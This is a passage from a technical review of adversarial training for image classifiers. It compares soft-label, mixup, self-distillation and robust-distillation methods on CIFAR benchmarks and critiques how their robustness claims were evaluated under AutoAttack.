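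Their remedy is to lower confidence along the path towards that region. They attack the noise-averaged classifier without a fixed budget, pick a random point on the first half of the line from the image to the result, and train on that point with the label

(1 − λ) × the classifier's own prediction for the clean image + λ × uniform

where λ is the fraction of the way along the line, from 0 to ½. If the classifier gives cat 0.8 on the clean image, the label at the halfway point gives cat 0.45. They stop halfway because the far end sometimes still shows the original class, and a uniform label would be wrong for it. At the clean end the classifier's own prediction replaces the hard label, a practice with its own literature.

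On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius rose from 0.720, the best earlier result, to 0.737. The gain is small, but gradient masking can't inflate it, because the radius comes from a proof and doesn't depend on an attack failing.

### Mixing two different images

Unlike the methods so far, which move from a clean image towards its perturbed version, mixup moves between two different images and mixes their labels in the same ratio. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) proves that training with ordinary mixup and no attacks minimises an upper bound on the loss under single-step attacks. Mixup doesn't protect against attacks with several steps.

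Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) add mixup to adversarial training in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*. They perturb each image in a batch, mix pairs of perturbed images and their labels, do the same separately with the clean images, and average the two losses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error on clean images from 4.43% to 12.32%. Adding mixup lowered it to 6.45%, and they report that the model stayed as robust.

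One of their explanations is that adversarial training leaves too much incidental detail in the network's internal features. They froze these features and trained a small network on them to reproduce 10,000 random labels. It reproduced 92.08% of the labels with features from ordinary training, 97.00% with features from adversarial training, and only 71.00% with features from adversarial training combined with a form of mixup that blends internal features.

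The order of mixing and attacking affects what the network learns. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) compared several orders on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. In the paper's own method, the attack perturbs both original images at once to most harm the prediction on their mixture, and it also adjusts the mixing ratio. The last column uses a shortened AutoAttack.

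| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb, no mixing | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Mix, then perturb | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Perturb, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Perturb both images through the mixture | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

Simple mixing, whether before or after perturbation, does not improve accuracy under AutoAttack. The "perturb, then mix" row follows Lamb and colleagues' procedure without its clean half. Clean accuracy falls slightly in this row, whereas it rose in their results, so their gain may come from mixing the clean images. The combined attack raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

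Bunk and colleagues also object that the mixed label depends only on the mixing ratio, even though the perturbations shift the mixed image too. Suppose the mixture is 80% cat image and 20% dog image, and the attack moves the cat image directly away from the dog image by a quarter of the distance between them. This cancels the shift toward the dog image caused by mixing, so the mixture is exactly the original cat image, but its label still assigns 0.2 to dog.

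Complete cancellation is very unlikely at the usual budget of 8/255. In this example, it would require the two images to differ by no more than 32/255 at every pixel value. Partial shifts are possible, but in thousands of dimensions a perturbation rarely points along the line between two particular images.

Bunk and colleagues try to correct the label by recomputing the mixing ratio from the mixture's position. This changed AutoAttack accuracy on a larger network from 52.64% to 52.69%, and they conclude that the problem seldom arises. The experiment can't support that conclusion if the code matches the printed formula. The formula measures the mixture's position between the two perturbed images, but the mixture lies on the line between them at exactly the original ratio, so the formula returns that ratio unchanged. A correction would need to measure the position relative to the clean images.

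### How did these defences fare under AutoAttack?

Three related defences lost between 24 and 40 points when Croce and Hein re-tested them. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) perturbs the label as well as the image. Adversarial interpolation training (Zhang and Xu, 2020) moves the image towards a second example and shifts part of the label's probability to classes other than the second example's. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) builds its perturbations without labels, by spreading apart the network's internal features for a whole batch. Feature scattering is relevant here because vertex mixup gets its highest scores when combined with it.

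The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The three columns after the claimed figure show accuracy under individual attacks from AutoAttack, and the last column shows accuracy under the full set.

| Defence | Clean | Claimed | PGD with automatic steps, cross-entropy | The same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Square Attack (no gradients) | AutoAttack |
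|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, first model | 92.80 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Bilateral, second model | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

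All three defences turned out to be less robust than plain adversarial training with hard labels, although they had been reported to be far more robust. They kept higher clean accuracy.

Tests with an improved attack that used the cross-entropy loss would have confirmed every claim. The drop in accuracy came from attacks that target one wrong class at a time. The targeted version of PGD also uses a different loss, but that explains only part of the drop. With the new loss and no chosen target, accuracy was 48.96% for feature scattering and 49.40% for adversarial interpolation, and choosing targets lowered each by about twelve more percentage points.

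Square Attack hardly exposed the problem, so withstanding a weak gradient-free or transferred attack proves little. The transferred attacks Lee, Lee and Yoon relied on are therefore weak evidence that vertex mixup is as robust as it looks. Croce and Hein's main comparison doesn't include vertex mixup, interpolated adversarial training or confidence-calibrated training.

Vertex mixup combined with feature scattering most needs such a test. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 82.31% under 20-step PGD and 69.50% under a 100-step attack with the margin loss. In the same experiments, feature scattering alone scored 58.29% under that margin-loss attack, about 22 points higher than Croce and Hein measured for it with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the combined network was slightly more accurate under a one-step attack (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%), whereas an effective attack would have lowered accuracy.

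The labels that gave 82.31% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 assign the true class 0.5 at the clean end and 0.7 at the perturbed end, so certainty rises with distance from the clean image. Labels that follow the original idea, with 1.0 at the clean end and 0.5 at the perturbed end, gave 53.42%. If the 82.31% were real robustness, it would count against softening labels with distance. More likely, these labels make the network harder for PGD to attack without making it much more robust.

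## Can a model relabel its own adversarial examples?

Most of the labels in the last section spread the probability taken from the true class evenly among the wrong classes, whereas a teacher's prediction gives more of it to the classes that the image resembles. In self-distillation, the teacher is a network with the same architecture as the student, or an earlier or averaged copy of the student. This may be circular, because such a teacher has learned from the same images and may pass on its mistakes.

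Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used self-distillation to smooth the logits and stochastic weight averaging to smooth the weights. The second method averages the network's weights from several points late in training. AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes a loss with three parts: the usual adversarial loss with the hard label, a distillation loss from an adversarially trained teacher, and a second distillation loss from a teacher with standard training. Chen and colleagues report higher clean and robust accuracy on five image datasets.

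Later experiments give a rough idea of how much the labels contributed. Dong and colleagues tested distillation from one adversarially trained teacher, using the settings Chen and colleagues suggest but without averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, this raised AutoAttack accuracy at the last epoch from 41.42% to 46.33%, while Li lists 49.4% for the full method. At the best checkpoint, distillation raised accuracy from 47.35% to 48.76%, compared with 49.3% for the full method. The labels therefore seem to account for more than half of the gain, but the full method also uses a second teacher, and the figures come from different papers.

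### Two corrections to the teacher's prediction

Dong and colleagues' own method follows from their label-noise theory, which implies that an adversarially trained network's prediction for a perturbed image should be a better label than the original hard one. They train such a network first, then train a student of the same architecture with this label for each perturbed image x′:

label = λ × teacher's prediction for x′ at temperature T + (1 − λ) × hard label

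Temperature corrects the teacher's confidence, and mixing in the hard label corrects its mistakes. The two made-up cases below show the difference. Distance is the total variation distance from the true distribution.

| | Cat | Dog | Other eight together | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right: true distribution** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.92 | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.22 |
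| Teacher at T = 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Teacher wrong: true distribution** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mixed with the hard label, λ = 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the first case, the teacher ranks the classes correctly but gives the top class too much probability, and a higher temperature fixes that. In the second, it ranks dog above cat, and no temperature can reverse that order or bring the distance much below 0.30. The hard label moves probability from every other class to cat, which can make cat the top class again.

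Dong and colleagues prove a theorem for each correction. If the teacher classifies a perturbed image correctly, some temperature T gives a distance no larger than before. If the teacher misclassifies the image, some λ does the same, provided that one class has a true probability of at least one half. As worded, both theorems are very weak, because T = 1 and λ = 1 leave the prediction unchanged and already satisfy them. Whether a correction strictly reduces the distance depends on the image. In the first case, mixing at λ = 0.6 would raise the probability of cat from the correct 0.70 to 0.82, so a single λ for all images is a compromise. But on a synthetic dataset with known label distributions, Dong and colleagues found that the best T and λ were nearly the same for almost all training examples.

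### Setting the temperature and the mixture

Nobody knows the true label distribution for real photographs, so Dong and colleagues choose T and λ to minimise the average of −ln(probability of the label) on held-out perturbed images. This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.92 on many held-out pictures, but only 70% of them are cats and the rest are dogs. The average loss is 0.82, and it falls to 0.61 if adjusting the temperature lowers the prediction to 0.70.

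This procedure departs from the theory behind it because the held-out perturbed images also inherit their labels from the originals. The loss therefore fits the probability that a perturbed image began as a cat, which may differ from the probability that it now shows one. The first probability is arguably the better target, because robust accuracy counts the original class as correct.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent for a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

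| Labels | T | λ | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch | Clean, best epoch | Clean, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | – | – | 47.35 | 41.42 | 82.67 | 84.91 |
| Fixed settings | 2 | 0.5 | 48.76 | 46.33 | 82.89 | 85.49 |
| Automatic settings | 1.47 | 0.8 | 49.05 | 48.80 | 84.26 | 84.47 |

Automatic settings nearly eliminate robust overfitting, cutting the drop in robust accuracy from the best epoch to the last from 5.93 points to 0.25. Compared with hard labels, robust accuracy is 7.38 points higher at the last epoch but only 1.70 points higher at the best one, which is the fairer comparison for anyone who stops early. Clean accuracy at the best epoch also rises by 1.59 points. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy at the best epoch rises by 1.57 and 1.09 points.

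The fixed and automatic settings differ mainly on images that the teacher gets wrong. For the first teacher prediction in the earlier table, the fixed settings give cat 0.85 and the automatic ones give it 0.86. For the second, the fixed settings give cat 0.62 and the automatic ones give it 0.43. The automatic settings therefore produce much softer labels for images that confuse the teacher, as difficulty-based smoothing does, and this may be why they reduce overfitting more.

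The main drawback is that the teacher needs a full run of adversarial training before the student can start, which roughly doubles the training time.

### Learning from past predictions

A network can also collect its labels while it trains. In temporal ensembling, training keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image:

average ← α × average + (1 − α) × current prediction

The loss keeps the hard label and adds a penalty when the current prediction differs from the average. In Li's tests on CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.7% to 50.6% at the best checkpoint and from 40.2% to 49.6% at the last one. The method needs storage for the averages but no second network. Ten probabilities for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take about 2 megabytes, and a thousand for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million would take about 5 gigabytes.

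Li's own method, self-guided label refinement, puts the running average into the label itself. It has three steps:

1. Average the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed versions of the image, with weights λ and 1 − λ.
2. Add the result to the image's running average, as above.
3. Train on r × running average + (1 − r) × hard label.

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 51.2% at the best checkpoint and 50.2% at the last. On a large WideResNet, accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 51.2% to 54.3%. Each update needs two forward passes by the paper's count, because the network also has to classify the clean image, although Li describes the method as free of extra computation. Chen and colleagues' combination needs four forward passes per update, plus two teachers trained in advance.

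Implementers should follow the method's equations rather than the printed pseudocode. The loss in the pseudocode leaves out the hard label and uses the clean image, so the model wouldn't train on adversarial examples.

### What do robust networks' predictions look like?

In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) started from the predictions of networks that were already robust. They measured the entropy of each prediction from two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, and compared the two. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

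The ordinary network was confident about almost every image, even those from CIFAR-100, most of which belong to classes it had never seen. The robust network was unsure about the CIFAR-100 images. It was also mostly unsure when it misclassified a CIFAR-10 image, while the ordinary network's confidence in its errors ranged from very high to very low. When ten-step PGD perturbed the image, the robust network's predicted distribution changed little, even if the attack succeeded.

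Wu and colleagues conclude that robust networks give smoother and better calibrated outputs, and that training labels should encourage both properties. The entropy measurements support the claim about smoothness more directly than the claim about calibration. The robust network was also less confident on average for clean images, so its high entropy on errors may partly reflect high entropy on everything. Smoother outputs don't necessarily produce robustness either, as the failures of label smoothing on clean images showed. The comparison is better read as a description of what adversarial training produces, and as a reason not to set its target probabilities to 1.

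### A teacher that follows the student

The method that Wu and colleagues propose, annealing self-distillation rectification, takes its labels from a second set of weights, a running average of the student's:

teacher weights ← 0.995 × teacher weights + 0.005 × student weights

The teacher predicts a distribution for the clean image at a temperature that falls during training, from 2.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10. The label mixes this prediction with the hard label, and the teacher's weight λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95. The temperature and λ both follow a cosine curve. At the start, when the teacher's prediction is nearly uniform, the label gives the true class a probability of about 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.37.

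A further rule lowers λ when the teacher makes a mistake. If d is the gap between the teacher's probability for its top class and its probability for the true class, then

λᵢ = λ − d, or zero if this is negative

If the teacher gives dog 0.6 and cat 0.3 for a picture of a cat, d is 0.3. Late in training, λᵢ is 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, and the label gives cat 0.65 × 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.545 and dog 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. Without the rule, dog would have 0.57 and cat 0.335. The true class always has the highest probability under the rule, because the hard label adds more than d to it, while the teacher's prediction puts it behind by only λᵢ × d.

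The student uses this soft label for both the attack and the update, which can weaken the training attack. Wu and colleagues found no obvious gradient masking in their tests. Running PGD for more than 16 steps barely lowered accuracy further, and PGD with a large enough budget reduced it to zero.

Each update requires one extra forward pass through the teacher. On one graphics card, this lengthened a CIFAR-10 epoch from 81 to 83 seconds with ResNet-18 and from 575 to 610 seconds with a large WideResNet.

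The table compares the four methods on CIFAR-10 with small ResNet-18 networks. All figures are AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, except for clean accuracy in the last column.

| Method | Hard labels, best / last | New labels, best / last | Gain at best | Clean accuracy at best, hard → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained teacher, automatic settings (Dong and colleagues) | 47.35 / 41.42 | 49.05 / 48.80 | 1.70 | 82.67 → 84.26 |
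| Temporal ensembling (Li's test) | 47.7 / 40.2 | 50.6 / 49.6 | 2.9 | 80.7 → 82.4 |
| Self-guided refinement (Li) | 47.7 / 40.2 | 51.2 / 50.2 | 3.5 | 80.7 → 82.9 |
| Annealed averaged teacher (Wu and colleagues) | 48.81 / 43.19 | 50.38 / 47.18 | 1.57 | 82.52 → 82.41 |

Li reports the largest gains, but over a weaker baseline. The clean accuracy of Li's hard-label network is about two points lower than in the other papers. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 22.7%, compared with 24.79% for Dong and colleagues' baseline and 24.95% for Wu and colleagues', so the 4.8-point gain there is probably less impressive than it looks.

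### Labels or averaged weights?

Wu and colleagues' averaged teacher is a classifier, so evaluating it directly shows the effect of weight averaging. They tested averaged weights and soft labels alone and together, which separates their effects more clearly than the results on Chen and colleagues' method do. The figures are AutoAttack accuracy in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Hard labels | Averaged weights only | Soft labels only | Both |
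|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.81 | 49.93 | 50.38 | 50.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.95 | 26.27 | 26.87 | 27.51 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 18.06 | 19.30 | 19.46 | 20.23 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 52.12 | 53.97 | 53.25 | 54.10 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.45 | 30.22 | 29.35 | 30.46 |
| WideResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 20.76 | 22.77 | 21.85 | 23.01 |

The benefits of soft labels and averaged weights overlap. Adding soft labels to averaged weights gains about one point on the small network but only 0.13 to 0.24 points on the large one, where averaged weights alone do better than soft labels alone on all three datasets. The large network's gains could be chance, since five training runs of the small network on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.18 points under 100-step PGD. Wu and colleagues reused the small network's temperature and mixing weights on the large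 one, so better settings might give the labels a larger effect.

### Is self-distillation circular?

The gradient formula from the first section shows what happens in the purely circular case. Let p be the network's current prediction for a perturbed image and y the hard label. If the training label is r·p + (1 − r)·y, and the update treats it as fixed, the gradient on the logits is

p − [ r·p + (1 − r)·y ] = (1 − r)(p − y)

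This is the hard-label gradient multiplied by 1 − r. The factor is the same for every image, so the soft label acts much like a lower learning rate and still pushes the true class's logit up without limit. A network can't learn which classes resemble each other from its own current prediction. Self-distillation can help only if the teacher's prediction differs from the student's. The methods above make them differ by using older or averaged weights, the clean image instead of the perturbed one, or a higher temperature.

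A difference between teacher and student is useful only if the teacher is better in some respect, and late in adversarial training it may not be. By then a network can classify almost every perturbed training image correctly, and its predictions for those images are close to the hard labels it has memorised. Its confidence also becomes less reliable. Li found that the gap between confidence and accuracy on perturbed test images grew from 0.18 at the best checkpoint to 0.43 at the last.

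Averaging weights protects against this only briefly. With a decay factor of 0.995, the weights in the average have a mean age of about 200 updates, or half an epoch on CIFAR-10. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that averaged weights also overfit increasingly once the learning rate has dropped. Averaging an image's predictions over many epochs could cover a longer period, but it removes only errors that change between epochs. If the network mistakes the same cat for a dog in every epoch, the averaged prediction will also be wrong.

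Annealing protects the student from an undertrained teacher by giving the teacher's labels less weight early in training. It doesn't protect the student from a teacher that overfits later, because Wu and colleagues' schedule gives the labels the most weight at the end. The weight, λ, is about 0.83 when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100 of 200, and it keeps rising while the teacher overfits. This may be why robust accuracy still falls by 3.20 points after the best checkpoint with their labels, compared with 0.25 points for Dong and colleagues, whose teacher stays fixed.

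The hard label always gives the original class, so it limits how far a teacher's mistakes can spread. Its weight varies widely between methods. Dong and colleagues' procedure gives it a weight of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues end with as little as 0.05 when the teacher is right. Li's refinement works best with a weight of 0.8, and reducing this to 0.2 lowered robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1%. In the same experiment, changing the temperature moved robust accuracy by up to two points even when the label was entirely hard and the temperature should have had no effect, so differences smaller than that mean little. The drop of more than six points is less likely to be noise, and it fits the idea that a network which relies mainly on its own recent predictions gets too little correction.

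Li also gave 40% of the training images random labels, to test whether self-made labels spread errors already in the data. With hard labels, the network eventually fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. With refined labels, its training accuracy never rose above the share of images with correct labels, so it didn't memorise the random ones.

None of this rules out circularity for adversarial examples, because in every method the teacher labels images it was trained on. This affects even the automatic settings of Dong and colleagues, who choose the temperature on held-out images but apply it to training images, where the teacher is probably more confident and might need a higher temperature. A cleaner test would split the training set in half, train one teacher on each half, and have each teacher label only the half it was not trained on.

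## What does a separate robust teacher's label add?

Self-distillation is limited because the teacher is no larger than the student and has usually learned from the same images. Adversarial distillation takes its labels from a separate, usually much larger network that has already been adversarially trained. The original purpose was compression, since adversarial training works best on large networks but phones need small ones. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) used a WideResNet teacher with 46.2 million weights and a MobileNetV2 student with 2.3 million. The student needs about 1.4% as much computation per image as the teacher.

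On CIFAR-10, the best of these methods raise a small network's AutoAttack accuracy by two to six points over TRADES, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Much of the gain in robustness doesn't require a large teacher.

### Three choices in the loss

Each method requires choosing whether the teacher labels the clean image x or the perturbed image x′, whether the hard label y stays in the loss, and which label the attack uses. In the formulas below, S and T are the student's and the teacher's predicted probabilities, and a subscript τ marks probabilities softened by a temperature. CE is the cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match.

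Goldblum and colleagues' method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), attacks with the hard label and updates with the teacher's:

attack: choose x′ to maximise CE(S(x′), y)

update: minimise α · τ² · KL(S_τ(x′), T_τ(x)) + (1 − α) · CE(S_τ(x), y)

The student learns to give the perturbed image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. By default α is 1, so the hard label affects only the attack. On CIFAR-10 τ is 30, which turns a teacher's label of cat 0.70 and dog 0.20 into roughly 0.112 and 0.107. The loss softens the student's output in the same way, so a student that matches this label still predicts 0.70 for cat at temperature 1. The logits don't grow as they do in defensive distillation, because the teacher was trained at temperature 1.

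Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the hard label entirely. Their method is robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD):

attack: choose x′ to maximise KL(S(x′), T(x))

update: minimise (1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x′), T(x))

There is no temperature, and the term for the perturbed image worked best with five times the weight of the clean one. (One equation in the paper prints the attack with the student's prediction for x instead of x′, which would leave nothing to maximise. The paper's table of losses has the correct form.)

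In adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, the teacher also classifies the perturbed image:

attack: choose x′ to maximise KL(S(x′), T(x′))

update: minimise (1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S_τ(x′), T_τ(x′))

The attack looks for the point within the budget where student and teacher disagree most, whether or not the student misclassifies it.

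Two other methods use the hard label to correct the teacher. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, train on α · T(x′) + (1 − α) · y, which is the same label that Dong and colleagues use, without their temperature. This method is called adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD). Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), from *Reliable Adversarial Distillation* (2021), responds to teachers that misclassify the student's adversarial examples. It weights the teacher's label by w, the probability that the teacher gives the true class on x′, raised to a power β:

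update: minimise w · KL(S_τ(x′), T_τ(x)) + (1 − w) · KL(S_τ(x′), S_τ(x))

With β = 1, the teacher's share of the training signal equals the probability it gives the true class, so a teacher that gives it 0.9 supplies 90% of the signal. The rest comes from the student's own prediction for the clean image, much as in TRADES.

| Method | Image that the teacher labels for the perturbed-image term | Hard label in the update | Label that drives the attack |
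|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Clean | Only if α is below 1 | Hard |
| RSLAD | Clean | No | Teacher's, for the clean image |
| AdaAD | Perturbed | No | Teacher's, for the perturbed image |
| AKD | Perturbed | Yes, mixed into the label | Hard |
| IAD | Clean | Only to set the teacher's weight | Hard |

### How do the students compare?

Goldblum and colleagues tested their students only with PGD and similar attacks, but two later papers ran AutoAttack on several methods with shared teachers. The first is by Zi and colleagues. The second, *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023), used a more robust teacher for CIFAR-10. In the table, all students are ResNet-18, both CIFAR-10 teachers are WRN-34-10, and the CIFAR-100 teacher is WRN-28-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.

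| Training | CIFAR-10, Zi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Lee, Cho and Kim | CIFAR-100, Lee, Cho and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 84.92 / 53.08 | 85.21 / 56.94 | 72.58 / 38.83 |
| Hard labels, PGD | 83.38 / 45.83 | 84.52 / 41.12 | 55.80 / 18.86 |
| TRADES | 81.93 / 49.23 | 82.46 / 47.09 | 53.56 / 22.02 |
| ARD | 83.93 / 49.19 | 85.04 / 49.49 | 61.51 / 24.77 |
| IAD | 83.24 / 49.10 | 84.33 / 50.09 | 59.92 / 25.15 |
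| AKD | – | 85.10 / 48.04 | 60.27 / 25.09 |
| RSLAD | 83.38 / 51.49 | 83.59 / 52.13 | 60.22 / 26.76 |
| AdaAD | – | 84.74 / 52.79 | 64.43 / 28.06 |

RSLAD and AdaAD have the highest robust accuracy. Discounting an unreliable teacher, as IAD does, makes little difference. On CIFAR-10, IAD is at most 0.6 points better than ARD and slightly worse in one of the two comparisons. AdaAD's clearest advantage over RSLAD is 4.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

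The gains over hard labels look larger than they are. Lee, Cho and Kim's hard-label network scores 41.12% on CIFAR-10, about what other groups measure at the last epoch, after robust overfitting has set in. Pang and colleagues' baseline with the same architecture reached 48.51%. AdaAD gains 11.7 points over the first baseline but only 4.3 over the second. Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs but ARD for only 200. With 300 epochs, ARD reached 49.70%, which cuts RSLAD's lead over it from 2.3 points to 1.8.

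Gradient masking probably doesn't explain RSLAD's lead. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, RSLAD's CIFAR-10 student scored 57.90%, compared with 56.89% for ARD and 54.27% for hard labels.

Huang and colleagues report 54.23% AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, higher than later papers found. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) lists an AdaAD student with 85.10% clean and 52.43% AutoAttack accuracy, trained with a larger WRN-34-20 teacher. Distillation can also fail to improve robustness. In a small comparison in *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), ARD with a ResNet-56 teacher raised a ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy from 81.33% to 84.01% but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.63% to 45.78%.

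### How much comes from the larger teacher?

Zi and colleagues also trained RSLAD students with a teacher no larger than the student. This separates the effect of the teacher's size from that of learning from a robust network that is already trained. Every row below is for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no separate teacher | 82.06% | 49.50% |
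| RSLAD with a ResNet-18 teacher | 81.14% | 50.75% |
| RSLAD with a WRN-34-10 teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% |

The small teacher accounts for 1.25 points of the 1.99-point gain in robust accuracy, and the larger one adds the other 0.74. The larger teacher matters more for clean accuracy, which rises by 2.24 points. Teachers larger than these made the student less robust.

This fits the self-distillation results in the last section, where Li's method reached similar clean and AutoAttack accuracy on the same architecture without a separate teacher. The two papers' training settings differ, so the figures don't show that the methods are equally good, but they give little reason to think that the robust gain on CIFAR-10 requires a large teacher.

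Maroto and colleagues always used a teacher with the same architecture as the student. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 gained only 0.67 points of accuracy under AutoAttack and lost 1.52 points on clean images. A larger network with a stronger training recipe improved on both, from 58.18% to 61.23% under AutoAttack and from 87.78% to 88.40% on clean images. Distillation can therefore improve large networks as well as compress them into smaller ones.

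They also found that the best teacher is one whose own training stopped early, and attribute this partly to the memorisation that sets in later. Averaging the labels of four similarly trained teachers raised the ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy slightly, from 47.66% to 47.96%.

### What does each choice change?

The label-noise account of adversarial training implies that the teacher should classify the perturbed image rather than the clean one, because the perturbation has changed what the image shows. Huang and colleagues make a related argument that a fixed label trains the student to give the same prediction everywhere within the perturbation budget, which makes the student too smooth and lowers its clean accuracy. However, a teacher makes more mistakes on perturbed images.

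Zi and colleagues tested RSLAD with the teacher labelling x′ instead of x in the perturbed-image term. Clean accuracy fell from 83.38% to 82.95% and AutoAttack accuracy from 51.49% to 51.26%, differences small enough that they could be due to chance. When the attack also used the teacher's prediction for x′, clean accuracy fell to 79.04% and AutoAttack accuracy to 49.83%.

That last version has almost the same loss as AdaAD, which did better than RSLAD in Lee, Cho and Kim's comparison. The teacher's gradient may explain this. AdaAD's attack uses the gradients of both networks with respect to the image, whereas an attack that treats the teacher's output as a constant at each step uses only the student's. If the gradient is the reason, how the attack searches matters more than which image the teacher labels.

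AdaAD's search takes a lot of computation because it runs the teacher forwards and backwards at every attack step. Goldblum and colleagues count about twelve times as many operations per image for a WRN-34-10 teacher as for a ResNet-18. If the teacher labels only clean images, its predictions can be stored in advance. ARD then takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training. In one test, ARD took 41.06 hours and ordinary adversarial training took 41.09.

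Giving some weight to the hard label on clean images raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. With a WideResNet teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, lowering ARD's α from 1 to 0.95 raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.70% and cut PGD accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28%. AKD instead uses the hard label on the perturbed image, where it corrects the teacher's errors. Maroto and colleagues found that, in this setup, a robust teacher's label should get most of the weight and the hard label a small share.

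**Label for the attack.** Starting from ARD with 300 epochs, Zi and colleagues substituted RSLAD's soft-label attack and its update, separately and then together. The attack alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.65 points and the update alone by 0.24. Together they raised it by 1.79 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.02. Goldblum and colleagues had reported that a similar change of attack lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Their tests used PGD and a high temperature, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the benefit of a soft-label attack remains uncertain.

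### Distillation as adversarial training on soft labels

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove that, for a fixed teacher and a fixed adversarial example, distillation is the same as adversarial training on the teacher's soft label. Write t for the teacher's probabilities on x and p for the student's on x′. The divergence splits into two sums:

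KL(t, p) = Σ tₖ ln(tₖ/pₖ) = −Σ tₖ ln pₖ + Σ tₖ ln tₖ

The first sum is the cross-entropy with t as the label. The second contains only the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the student. The two losses therefore differ by a constant and have the same gradient with respect to each logit, pₖ − tₖ, which is the formula from the first section.

The equality holds only if the teacher's distribution comes first in the divergence, because KL(t, p) and KL(p, t) are different quantities. Several of the earlier papers print the student first. Taken literally, that order has the same optimum but a different gradient away from it.

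The result applies to the update, after the attack has chosen its image. For RSLAD it also applies to the attack. The teacher's label for x stays fixed while x′ moves, so maximising the divergence selects the same perturbation as maximising the cross-entropy. The result doesn't apply to AdaAD's attack, because the second sum changes with x′. Suppose both networks give cat 0.5 and dog 0.5 at some perturbed image. The cross-entropy there is 0.69, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy could choose that image, but the divergence is zero because the networks agree.

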